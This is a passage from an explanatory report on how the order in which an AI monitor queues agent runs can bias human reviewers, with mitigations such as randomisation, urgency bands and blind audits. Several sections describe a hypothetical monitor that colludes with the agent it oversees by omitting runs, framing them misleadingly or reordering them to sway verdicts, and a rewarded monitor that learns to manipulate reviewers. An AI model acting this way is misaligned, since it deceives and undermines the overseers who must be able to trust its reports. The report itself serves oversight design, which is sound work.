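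Language models create the same loop when they answer routine questions and pass uncertain ones to experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that is given a model's confidence in each answer but has to learn how often answers at each confidence level are correct. It gets this feedback only on questions sent to experts. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, the system may start accepting every answer at that level. It then gets no more feedback on those answers, so it can't discover that it has overestimated their accuracy.

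Their remedy is to assume that the model is as inaccurate as the evidence plausibly allows. In a trial of 50,000 questions, if all *n* reviewed answers at a level were correct, their formula gives an accuracy of *e* to the power −13.2/*n*. That is about 1% after three correct answers, 88% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. The system therefore keeps sending answers to experts until it has a substantial record, unless the experts' queue is so long that the delay would do more harm than the likely errors. Saketos and colleagues prove that when each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the point where review is worthwhile, the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

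Both remedies work only if the future resembles the past. In each model, the harm rate of a type of post, or the accuracy at a confidence level, never changes. But AI developers update their agents often, and a kind of run that was safe in the old version may be dangerous in the new one. If the selector still relies on the old labels, it will have little uncertainty about those runs and will send reviewers few or none of the ones that could correct its estimate.

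## How far a model that chooses the order could move verdicts

Judges, loan officers and interviewers showed order effects even though nobody had arranged their cases to produce them. When the order is random, these effects push verdicts in different directions from day to day, but a model that chooses the order could push them the same way every day. How far it could push them depends partly on what has shaped its choices.

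### Three kinds of selector

An *accidental selector* ranks cases by estimated risk, like the software company's monitor. Nobody trained it on how its order affects people, so any such effect is unintended. The effect can still be systematic, because if every queue opens with the worst run, every reviewer starts the day with the same comparison in mind.

A *rewarded selector* is one whose training favoured some pattern of verdicts. Suppose the company wants fewer false alarms, so it rewards its monitor each time reviewers fail a run it flagged. The monitor can earn more reward by detecting problems better or by choosing an order that makes reviewers harsher. Training could therefore produce such an order even if nothing in the monitor represents a goal of influencing people.

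A *strategic selector* tries to produce a particular verdict. For example, a monitor built on the same model as the agent under review might try to get that agent's runs passed. It would usually have stronger tools than order, since it could leave runs out, describe them misleadingly, or choose which facts come to light, which can sway even a perfectly rational reviewer. Order would matter most if the company audited for all three, because those audits could miss a reordered queue that still contains every case and every true transcript.

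### Four premises

The worry that a selector could use order to influence verdicts rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers' verdicts depend on the order of the cases.
2. The dependence is predictable enough for a selector to use.
3. The selector controls the order that reviewers actually follow.
4. Something rewards the selector for using it.

Accidental bias needs less. Verdicts can shift by accident whenever order matters and reviewers follow the selector's list.

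The evidence that order matters is good in general but weak for any particular job. Studies of people checking AI outputs have found little effect. Pesenti and colleagues found only a small one when people corrected a model's image outputs, even though they had included difficult images in case obvious ones hid an effect. So order probably matters very little for outputs that people can check at a glance. Their result is less reassuring about close judgement calls, where asylum judges and baseball umpires showed the largest effects.

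### Learning how people respond

Predictability is harder to establish, because some reviewers lean away from the previous verdict and others lean towards it, and no theory reliably predicts which will happen. A selector would not need a theory if it had enough data. If reviewers fail about half of close cases, an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-percentage-point difference in failure rates between two orders would require about 7,200 verdicts on close cases in total, but a 23-point difference would require only about 150.

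If 40 of the software company's 200 daily verdicts were close, the smaller effect would take about 180 working days to detect and the larger one about four. At seven alerts a day, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's monitor sent cases to people, the smaller effect would take almost three years to detect, even if every alert were a close call. Training can favour one order on weaker evidence, but it could then easily favour the wrong one.

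The best evidence that a machine can learn to steer people comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a small neural network to imitate people doing a task, using data from ordinary sessions. They then trained a second network against the imitation and rewarded it when the imitation behaved as they wanted. This gave the second network far more practice than it could have had with real people. They then tested the second network on new volunteers.

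| Task | People behind the imitation | People tested | What the network controlled | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | When each square paid | 70% chose the target | 50% |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | Order of the trials | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors |
| Trust game, network seeking profit | 232 | 209 | Repayments | Higher earnings | Random repayments |
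| Trust game, network seeking fairness | 232 | 155 | Repayments | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

In the first task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and learned after each pick whether it had earned them a cent. The network had to assign 25 rewards to each square, but it chose when. It placed many of the rewards for the square it was steering people away from on turns when they were unlikely to pick it. The 50% used for comparison is the share that equal rewards would suggest, and was not measured in a control group.

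In each of the trust game's ten rounds, people decided how much of 20 units to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the network chose how much to give back.

Neither task is much like choosing a review order, because the network handed out rewards and money, while a selector doesn't pay reviewers for their verdicts. The key-press task is closer, because the network controlled only the sequence. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for a common shape but not press it for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the trials. The network rearranged the trials without access to their responses.

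The new order added 2.2 errors in 350 trials, or 0.6 percentage points. If all the extra errors fell on the 35 rare trials, the error rate on those rose by about 6 percentage points. But the random-order figure seems to come from the 770 people recruited earlier to train the imitation, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. The task also tests alertness more than judgement, because every rare trial showed the same kind of shape and nobody had a close case to compare with a clear one.

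A selector trained against a poor imitation of people would lose most of its influence. In simulations, a network trained on human data got the human imitation to choose the target 76% of the time. A network trained against a standard learning algorithm managed 58%, less than a third as far above 50%. The imitation can be small. Dezfouli and colleagues used ten internal units for the choice task, eight for the key-press task and three for the trust game. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency that employed him, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering".

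### Other attempts at the same task

Steering people in the choice task doesn't require a trained network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a competition on this task with 3,521 participants in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Their own entry was a hand-written rule that made the target option give rewards in a regular pattern as long as the person kept choosing it. The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who faced Dezfouli's network.

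The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that mathematical models of choice shaped behaviour better than psychological principles did, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their psychological rule beat every other entry. The two conclusions may concern different parts of the competition, because some entries could react to each choice and others had to fix all the rewards in advance. The reported differences imply that the best fixed schedule reached about 65%, so reacting to each choice added only about five points. A selector that sets its queue each morning might therefore lose little by not reacting to each verdict.

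These effects are large for a laboratory game and may be much smaller elsewhere. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues estimate their rule's effect at 1.16 standard deviations. They also cite an analysis of *nudges* (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to influence people) that estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished results.

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined what such steering changes in people. They fitted networks with only four internal units to behaviour in the choice and key-press tasks, then looked for *fixed points*, the preferences a fitted network would settle into if the same event kept happening. When the event was an unrewarded pick, the fixed-point preference for one option rose from about 44% to 75%, after converting the paper's log odds to probabilities.

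One version of the *Attractor Inversion* abstract limits the change in the choice task to unrewarded picks, while another describes a change in the whole pattern of responses. Either way, a large change in a fitted network can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the key-press task, the fixed point for the rare shape switched sign, yet Dezfouli's participants made only about two more errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes what happens when a shape repeats endlessly, and the rare shape never appeared often enough for that to apply.

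George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that a person's baseline predicted how strongly it affected them (a correlation of −0.60). If they measured the effect as a change from baseline, part of this correlation would be a statistical artifact, because people whose measured baseline was low by chance would tend to show a bigger rise. The fitted slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 expected if the baseline did not predict where people ended up. It is therefore doubtful that a selector could identify susceptible reviewers in advance.

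### A model that chose the order to reduce bias

The closest test of a model choosing a review order used the model to try to make people more accurate. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022), 90 online workers read product reviews one at a time and said whether the product interested them. One network simulated each worker's decisions and tracked how earlier decisions might be affecting later ones. A second network used this information to choose the next review. A decision counted as correct if it matched the star rating given by whoever wrote the review.

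| Order of the reviews | Correct on poorly rated products | Correct on well-rated products |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 58% |
| Chosen by a network, first training method | 89% | 76% |
| Chosen by a network, second training method | 89% | 71% |

Overall agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, but probably not because of order alone. The network seems to have picked from a larger pool of reviews, so workers given an order it chose may have seen different, easier reviews. The figures suggest this too, since gains of 8 points on one kind of product and at least 13 on the other can hardly average 7 unless almost all of the products were poorly rated or the mix of products differed between orders. Star ratings are also an odd standard, since a reader can be uninterested in a book that someone else loved.

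Echterhoff and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between a worker's decision and the number of decisions since their last yes. This correlation would be negative even without any order effect, because picky workers rarely say yes and go a long time between yeses. The study is better evidence that a company could build such a selector with ordinary methods than that the selector would have a large effect.

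### Whether reviewers follow the list

People don't always follow the order a selector gives them. Many Canvas graders skipped around their lists, and a break between cases weakened the interviewers' bias. Splitting a list among reviewers also reduces the selector's control. With random assignment, two neighbouring cases go to the same person half the time when there are two reviewers and a tenth of the time when there are ten. Splitting the list is less effective against a general change in standards, because every reviewer still works from top to bottom.

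### A limit on reordering

Suppose one reviewer follows the list exactly and reacts only to the previous verdict. Let *Y*ₜ be 1 if case *t* passes and 0 if it fails. The chance that case *t* passes is

*a*ₜ + β*Y*ₜ₋₁.

Here *a*ₜ is the chance of a pass at the start of the queue or after a fail, and β is the change in that chance after a pass. A negative β means the reviewer is less likely to pass an item after a pass than after a fail. The main regression in the study by Chen and colleagues has the same form.

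Let *T* be the expected number of passes in a queue of *n* cases. Every case except the last comes just before another case, so adding up the chances gives

*T* = Σ*a*ₜ + β(*T* − E[*Y*ₙ]),

where E[*Y*ₙ] is the chance that the last case passes. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (Σ*a*ₜ − βE[*Y*ₙ]) / (1 − β).

Reordering the cases leaves Σ*a*ₜ unchanged, so order affects the expected number of passes only through the last case's chance of passing, which must stay between 0 and 1. Reordering can therefore change that number by at most |β|/(1 − β), however long the queue is. For a negative β, that is never more than half a case.

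Each pass lowers the next case's chance of passing by the same amount. The total reduction therefore depends on how many passes there are, not on where they fall, except that a pass on the last case has no later case to affect. Any single case's chance can still change by up to |β|. The table applies both limits to the lean of asylum judges on similar same-day cases and to that of moderate loan officers on flat pay.

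| Size of the lean | Most that order can move one case | Most that order can move the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 0.03 verdicts |
| 23 points | 23 points | 0.19 verdicts |

When three cases with *a* values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are reviewed in that order and β is −0.23, the middle case passes 53% of the time and the expected total is 1.61 passes. Reversing the order lowers the middle case's pass rate by 14 points, to 39%, and the expected total by about 0.1, to 1.50.

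In this model, order can change which runs fail but has little effect on how many fail. A strategic selector trying to influence the verdicts on ten of the 100 runs in a queue could change the expected number of passes among those ten by at most 0.33 with the smaller lean and 2.3 with the larger one. Verdicts on the other 90 would offset nearly all of that change, so a company that tracked only its overall failure rate would see almost no difference.

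These limits compare the best order with the worst. Compared with a random order in which half the cases pass, a selector could move one case only about half as much in either direction. The same formula applies to a reviewer who leans towards the previous verdict, for whom β is positive. With a β of 10 points, for example, the total could move by 0.11 verdicts.

### Where the limit fails

The limit on the total holds only if the previous verdict affects every case equally, which is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues found that umpires were on average 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, with a clear effect on close pitches and almost none on obvious ones. When the effect varies between cases, the total depends on which cases follow a pass, and the losses no longer cancel out.

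Suppose an average lean of 3.3 points over 100 runs comes entirely from 20 close ones, each with a lean of 16.5 points. Order could then change the total by up to 3.3 verdicts, about a hundred times the limit in the simple model. We can't tell from the asylum judges' average which situation applied to them, although the larger effects among moderate judges suggest that the reactions were uneven.

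The limit also rises if reviewers are influenced by more than the previous verdict. Suppose each pass among the last 20 verdicts lowers the next run's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The combined effect on any run is at most 10 points, but order could change the total by up to about one verdict, ten times the limit if the previous verdict alone had the full 10-point effect. A lasting anchor could move the total further. If one shocking run made a reviewer 3 points harsher for the rest of the day, reviewing it first instead of last among 100 runs could change the total by up to three verdicts.

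The formula also fails when a reviewer's standard changes, because *a*ₜ then depends on a case's position as well as on the case. But reviewers also bring a standard of their own, which limits how much the order can change it. In the circle experiment described in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, larger circles got higher scores even in first position, where the workers had nothing to compare them with.

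The formula also assumes that the reviewer finishes the queue. If the reviewer runs out of time, the order determines which bad runs go unread, and this selection effect can be far larger than any limit given here.

Finally, some reviewers give a single verdict on a whole system, such as whether an agent is safe to release. A limit of half a case is not reassuring when there is only one case, but the experiments on trust mostly found small order effects or none.

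### What would reward a selector for using order

A company could train a monitor to influence its reviewers without meaning to. If the monitor's reward depends on what reviewers do with its queue, changing their verdicts can raise that reward. Changing verdicts brings no such benefit when a monitor is trained only to predict the verdicts in old logs. It can also help a monitor get selected if the company compares several and keeps whichever has the most flags confirmed.

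Even then, the incentive to use order is often weak. In the simple model, order changes the number of confirmed flags by less than a fifth of a verdict per queue. With uneven reactions, it might add a few in every hundred, while a better detector could replace dozens of false alarms with real problems. A reward for the total number of confirmed flags would therefore mostly favour better detection. A reward tied to particular verdicts, such as passes for one company's agent, would give a stronger incentive to use order, because changes elsewhere in the queue wouldn't reduce the reward.

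Developers may also have good reasons to reward a selector for its effect on verdicts. Echterhoff and colleagues, for example, trained theirs to make each decision depend less on earlier ones. The result depends on whether the measure of success captures what the developer wants, and their measure would partly have tracked how picky the workers were.

A strategic selector needs no reward for each verdict, but it does need data on how its own reviewers react.

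### An estimate for AI oversight

The difference between the most and least favourable orders is probably 3 to 20 percentage points for a close case and probably under one point for a clear case. These estimates for verdicts on AI outputs are inferred from other fields. They assume that the reviewer follows the list, finishes it, and judges the same set of cases in both orders.

The lower end is close to the asylum judges' 3.3 points. Those judges decided only about two asylum cases a day, after hearings typically lasting several hours, so reviewers with five minutes per transcript could easily be swayed more by the order. The upper end is a little below the loan officers' 23 points, which came from a small sample of officers who weren't paid for accuracy. The interviewers' 6 and 13 points fall in between, as do the rough 6 points for the rare trials in the key-press task.

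If 20 of the 100 runs in a queue were close, a range of 3 to 20 points would mean a difference of 0.6 to 4 verdicts per queue. The shift from a random order would be about half that. A rewarded or strategic selector would need a lot of data on its reviewers to get near the top of the range. An accidental selector would usually have a smaller effect, and nobody could predict whether it would make reviewers harsher or more lenient.

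The range could be too high if written criteria keep reviewers' standards steady, as they may have for the Lausanne professors. It could be too low if a late position makes reviewers miss evidence as well as judge it differently, as happened with one type of defect in the code-review experiment.

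## Ways to protect reviewers and what they cost

Paying reviewers for accuracy, giving them more time and correcting their scores afterwards can all reduce order effects, but the selector still controls the queue. A company can remove that control by having separate software randomize the order. The edited test may then follow the deleted database on one day and a routine repair on another, and the selector can't choose the items around it to make it look better or worse.

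Random order stops reviewers' errors from favouring the same agent or the same verdict every day, and it makes those errors measurable. Reviewers still don't judge each case independently, as the asylum judges showed, so the verdict on any single run can depend on its random place in the order.

### What random order delays

Random order takes no extra reviewer time, but it delays urgent cases. Suppose one of the software company's 200 runs is a serious incident, such as an agent still deleting customer data. The two reviewers take 100 runs each and spend 4.8 minutes on each run. A perfect ranking puts the incident first, so a reviewer opens it at once, whereas in random order it waits four hours on average.

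Urgency bands remove most of this delay. The selector sorts the runs into bands of, say, 20 urgent, 60 less urgent and 120 routine runs, and the software shuffles the runs within each band. The reviewers finish one band before starting the next.

| Where the incident is | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First in a ranked queue | None | None |
| Anywhere in a random queue | 4 hours | 7 hours 55 minutes |
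| Urgent band | 22 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Less urgent band | 2 hours | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Routine band | 5 hours 34 minutes | 7 hours 55 minutes |

The bands help only if the selector recognises the incident. An incident in the routine band waits longer on average than it would in a random queue. If the selector put nine in ten serious incidents in the urgent band and the rest in the routine band, serious incidents would wait about 53 minutes on average. The company could also take the most alarming cases out of the queue and phone someone about them.

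Bands are even more useful when reviewers can't finish the queue, because the unread runs all come from the bottom of the list. A random order would leave some of the worst runs unread.

The selector still has some influence over the review order because it assigns each run to a band. The urgent band will probably contain mostly bad runs, so reviewers will still start each day with the worst behaviour and may judge the later bands against it. Using more bands shortens the wait for the worst cases but gives the selector more control over the order, and 200 bands of one run each would be the same as a ranked queue.

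### Ordinary runs among the flagged ones

The company needs to audit a random sample of the runs that the selector never flags, and it can mix them into the queue unmarked. Auditing 20 runs a day would take 96 minutes, a tenth of the two reviewers' time, and would displace the 20 flagged runs with the lowest scores.

The audit lets the company estimate how much its monitor misses, although a sample this small will usually miss a rare problem. It also produces verdicts on kinds of run that the monitor doesn't flag, which the company can use to retrain the monitor. The audit does little to reduce order effects, and it can't balance a very lopsided queue. If 180 of 200 flagged runs were bad, replacing 20 of them at random with harmless runs would still leave about 162 bad ones.

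Audited runs should look like the other runs under review, because reviewers who know a run came from ordinary traffic will expect to find nothing wrong and may read it less carefully. Evans and colleagues showed that this kind of mixing is practical by adding extra mammograms to radiologists' normal work. Agent transcripts are harder to disguise because an audited run has a low suspicion score and no flagged passage, so a reviewer who can see scores or flags will recognize it immediately.

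Random audits also reduce privacy, because someone reads ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones. Privacy is one of OpenAI's reasons for showing people only the suspicious ones. A company could remove names first, but a long transcript of someone's work may still identify them.

### Hiding the selector's score

Hiding the score until the reviewer has given a verdict keeps the audit disguised and prevents the reviewer from anchoring on the score. The best evidence for this comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. The software can hide the first reader's opinion and show the second reader only the word "Entered".

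Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared about 380,000 women whose second reader used this setting with about 740,000 whose second reader did not. They estimated that when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's opinion and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women in each group.

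So second readers seem to have followed a warning but not an all-clear. This matters for a review queue because a monitor's flag is also a warning. However, nobody assigned the setting at random. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women in the group with hidden opinions (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they had no earlier opinion to follow, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Reviewers may trust a model's score more or less than radiologists trust a colleague.

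Hiding opinions did not clearly change the number of cancers found. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the opinion was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. Cooper and colleagues warn that differences between screening centres could also explain this gap.

Hiding the monitor's output deprives reviewers of information. Nobody can read a million-token transcript in five minutes, so reviewers need something to direct them to the relevant part. The company could show them only the passages the monitor flagged, ask for a verdict, and then reveal the monitor's score and argument and allow a revision. If it kept both verdicts, it would also learn how strongly the score affected its reviewers. They would still see only the passages the monitor chose, so that selection could still bias them. Adding a few randomly chosen passages would help a little, but reviewers would have more to read.

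Hiding the monitor's score achieves little if the queue is ranked by it, because a run's position roughly reveals the score. Urgency bands reveal less, but a reviewer who has just started the day will guess that the first runs are urgent. Scattering some of the audited runs through the urgent band would make that guess less reliable, but each one would delay the urgent runs behind it by about five minutes.

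### A second reviewer with a different order

If two reviewers see the same runs in the same order, the neighbouring runs bias both reviewers' judgments in the same direction, so they may agree on a mistake. Giving them different orders makes such mistakes more likely to appear as disagreements, which a third person can settle.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in the same English screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 37,688 batches of mammograms, from 1.19 million women, to have two readers go through them in either the same order or opposite orders. The researchers expected readers to become less alert towards the end of a batch, so opposite orders would give each woman's images a better chance of being read by at least one alert reader.

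| | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 points (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 points (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 points (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reading the mammograms in opposite orders made no clear difference to any outcome. One reason is that the loss of alertness it was meant to counter did not appear. According to NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers recalled fewer women as they worked through about 40 mammograms, but this did not affect how many cancers they found.

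The trial provides less evidence about contrast. Readers recalled only about 5% of women, so most cases followed a "no recall" verdict whichever order they were read in. If every reader had leaned against the previous verdict by 3.3 percentage points, as the asylum judges did, reading in opposite orders would have raised the disagreement rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. Even with 1.19 million women, the trial was too small to detect that. Also, as *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* notes, most centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden some disagreements.

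The trial is still a good reason not to expect much from reversing the order alone. Reversal is also weak in a ranked queue because the runs in positions 40 and 42 are about equally bad, so the edited test in position 41 follows a similar run in either order. Giving each reviewer a separate random order would vary the neighbours more. The second reviewer doesn't need urgency bands, because the first has already dealt with the urgent runs.

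Most of the benefit of a second reviewer probably comes from having another person look. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who did not see each other's opinions. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false alarms. Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 extra readings.

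To get a second opinion on every run, the software company would have to add two reviewers or review half as many runs. It could instead reserve second opinions for runs the first reviewer marked as close calls. If the first reviewer marked 40 of the 200 runs, the extra work would be 20%. But this would miss runs where the order had made the first reviewer confidently wrong. And because both reviewers see only the runs the selector picked, a second opinion can't reveal what the selector left out.

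### Showing the same run twice

The company could also show a reviewer the same run twice, some weeks apart and among different runs. If the reviewer rejects the edited test in March and approves it in April, the change can't be due to the run itself.

Repeats are most useful when the company keeps a ranked queue, because the same run can appear near the top once and near the bottom later. In a random queue, the company can measure the effect of position more quickly from ordinary verdicts, and repeats mainly measure how inconsistent a reviewer is overall.

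Ten repeats a day would take 48 minutes, or 5% of the reviewers' time. The results would be imprecise at first. If a reviewer changed 15 of 50 verdicts, the true rate of change could be between about 17% and 43%. A change doesn't show which verdict was wrong, and a reviewer who gives the same verdict twice may have been wrong both times.

Reviewers who see a memorable run again, such as one that deleted a database, may recognise it and repeat their first verdict to seem consistent. A longer gap between the two reviews makes this less likely but gives their standards more time to change for other reasons. Half of the repeated runs should therefore appear earlier in the queue than they did the first time, and half later, so that a general change in standards over the weeks isn't mistaken for an effect of position.

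Repeats don't correct verdicts by themselves. The company has to act on the results, such as by sending a reviewer's close calls to a colleague. It should also keep the results from the selector, because a strategic selector could exploit them.

### Keeping the selector separate

If the same model writes the code and decides which runs people check, it may favour its own work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on *self-preference*, in which AI judges rate their own outputs higher because those outputs are more familiar to them. A selector built on another developer's model should be less prone to this bias and less likely to cooperate with the agent under review.

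A separate selector can still cause order effects by accident. It may also not be fully independent, because models from different developers can learn from similar data and miss the same problems. To use one, the company might have to accept a weaker monitor, pay for another service and send that service confidential transcripts.

It is cheaper to separate the tasks, with one model scoring the runs and ordinary software drawing the review order and the audit sample. The company should then train the scoring model on verdicts from audited and double-read runs, rather than rewarding it whenever reviewers confirm a flag.

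### Letting a model correct the bias

Echterhoff and colleagues, who had a network choose the order of product reviews, also tried to correct decisions after people had made them. They used 26,174 admissions decisions by 117 reviewers for a graduate programme at a large American university. They did not reorder real applicants because they considered live admissions experiments ethically questionable.

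The method estimates the likelihood that earlier decisions have influenced a reviewer, based on how many applicants the reviewer has rejected since last accepting one. The estimate rises with each consecutive rejection. A separate program, trained on the admissions committee's final decisions, predicts whether the committee would accept the applicant. If the method classifies the reviewer as influenced and the program predicts an acceptance, the method changes a rejection to an acceptance.

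Overall agreement with the committee rose by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose from 90% to 97% for applicants the committee accepted and stayed at 84% for those it rejected. The correlation used to measure bias barely changed, from −0.25 to −0.24.

The gain may therefore have little to do with order. The program agreed with the committee 98% of the time, so using it to overrule reviewers would raise agreement even if their previous decisions had never influenced them. Overruling reviewers the same number of times at random points in the sequence would have tested this. The published rule also never changes an acceptance to a rejection, although the main risk described in the paper was that reviewers accept weak applicants after a long series of rejections.

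The product-review experiment did test a new order, and a simple rule helped there too. Alternating between strong and weak products, depending on the worker's last decision, raised agreement by 3 points, compared with 7 for the networks. Some bias remained in every version, with the correlation weakening from −0.22 in random order to −0.20 with the simple rule and −0.15 with the better network.

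Using such a network to protect reviewers would again let a model choose the order. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that this adds no risk compared with an arbitrary order, because the reviewer sees the same information and still makes the decision. But their method works only if the order affects decisions, so this isn't reassuring. They also say it is difficult to tell what strategy their networks used. A company would have to check that the network was making its reviewers more accurate rather than just more agreeable to whoever trained it, a check that random order doesn't need.

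### Replacing people with AI judges

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, October 2026) suggests that a company would not avoid order effects by letting AI judges give the verdicts, even though they don't get tired. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) each judged the same 30 research proposals 200 times, accepting or rejecting them one after another in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

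Some of the gap would appear even if the previous verdict had no influence. After Gemini accepts a proposal, the other 29 include one fewer acceptable proposal than they would after a rejection. If its verdict on each proposal never changed with the order, the gap would still be 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. But Gemini was more lenient in some batches than in others, which makes neighbouring verdicts more alike and hides part of any lean away from the previous verdict.

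Li and Ding deal with both problems by fitting a statistical model:

log odds of acceptance = *q* + β × (previous proposal accepted) + γ × (first in the batch) + *u*.

Here *q* is the proposal's quality in the judge's view, and *u* is how lenient the judge is in that batch. Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A negative β means that the judge is less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one than after rejecting it. β was negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was −0.53, so a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection has a 37% chance after an acceptance. For Claude Haiku it was −1.06, which lowers the same 50% to 26%. Haiku's verdicts also depended on the two proposals before the previous one.

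These shifts of 13 and 24 points are at least as large as most of those found in people. Being first in a batch also mattered. With six equally good proposals, the estimates for Haiku imply that it would accept the first one 91% of the time and the second 42%. All three models were small and cheap and judged one set of proposals, so stronger models may behave differently. Within this experiment, though, the statistical model predicted well. Of the 36 rates it predicted for 100 new batches, 34 fell within its 95% intervals.

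A company can give an AI judge each case in a fresh context, with no previous verdict in it. This costs more, because the judge must process the instructions again each time, and the judge has no other cases for comparison. The company can also have the judge assess the same cases in many orders, which would be impractical with people.

Li and Ding compare random shuffles with a *Williams square*, a set of orders in which every case appears once in each position and comes directly after every other case once. For the four runs A to D, it could look like this:

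| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Averaging the judge's verdicts on each case is usually enough to find the best case, provided that it is clearly better than the next. In simulations with six cases, the Williams square improved the chance of finding the best one by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge like Haiku and made no clear difference for a judge like Gemini. For an ordinary queue of 200 runs, the square would need 200 orders and 40,000 verdicts, which would take people 3,200 hours at 4.8 minutes per verdict.

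Comparing two groups is harder, for example when a company wants to know which of two agents behaves better. Suppose agent X's two runs have qualities of −3 and 1 on the log-odds scale, and agent Y's are both −1, so both agents average −1. An AI judge would pass X's runs 5% and 73% of the time, for an average of 39%. It would pass each of Y's runs 27% of the time. Averaging the verdicts makes X look better only because its quality varies more.

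More data makes this mistake look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality but different amounts of variation. Averaging the verdicts wrongly found a significant difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. A test based on the statistical model gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Li and Ding therefore recommend combining random shuffles with the statistical model.

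Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know what share of each agent's runs the judge accepts, 39% and 27% are the right figures, and X really does better. The statistical model instead estimates average quality on the log-odds scale. It seems most useful when the acceptance rate is only an imperfect sign of something else the company cares about.

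A test on real data is less convincing than the simulations. The three judges compared two methods for finding connections between statistical terms, and Li and Ding treated an earlier human assessment as the right answer. Averaging gave the right answer for the OpenAI model, no clear answer for Claude and a confidently wrong one for Gemini. The statistical model was right for the first two and inconclusive for Gemini. But the human assessment came from a 2020 paper, co-written by Li, that introduced the method the assessment favored.

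AI judges also respond to how an agent describes its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how another AI had supposedly verified them. With or without the account, the judges caught nearly every wrong recommendation, because the evidence against it was always visible. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%, while the two strongest models barely changed.

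Replacing people with AI judges would exchange one set of order effects for another that is easier to measure, but it would also remove the independent human check that oversight is meant to provide. Order effects could also bias the AI monitor that selects what reviewers see first. If it reads several transcripts in one context, its scores may depend on the order in which it reads them.

### What Article 14 requires

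The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, meaning over-reliance on the system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves bias and the right decision is often unknown.

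Article 14 doesn't mention which cases overseers see or in what order. A ranked list is arguably an output, so trusting the top of the list too much could be automation bias. But a reviewer who passes the edited test because it came after the deleted database is not over-relying on any output. The article requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications separately, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities, but it sets no rule about the order in which they work.

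Many selectors will fall outside the rule anyway. The high-risk list covers uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and a monitor for coding agents probably isn't on it. Even in a listed field, a developer might argue that its selector only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which can exempt a system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the European Commission calls for a narrow reading of that exemption in its draft guidelines.

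Under amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. European standards bodies are meanwhile working out the details. A draft standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026 and has a section on automation bias and human factors. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that such standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, which is one way order effects could enter the rules.
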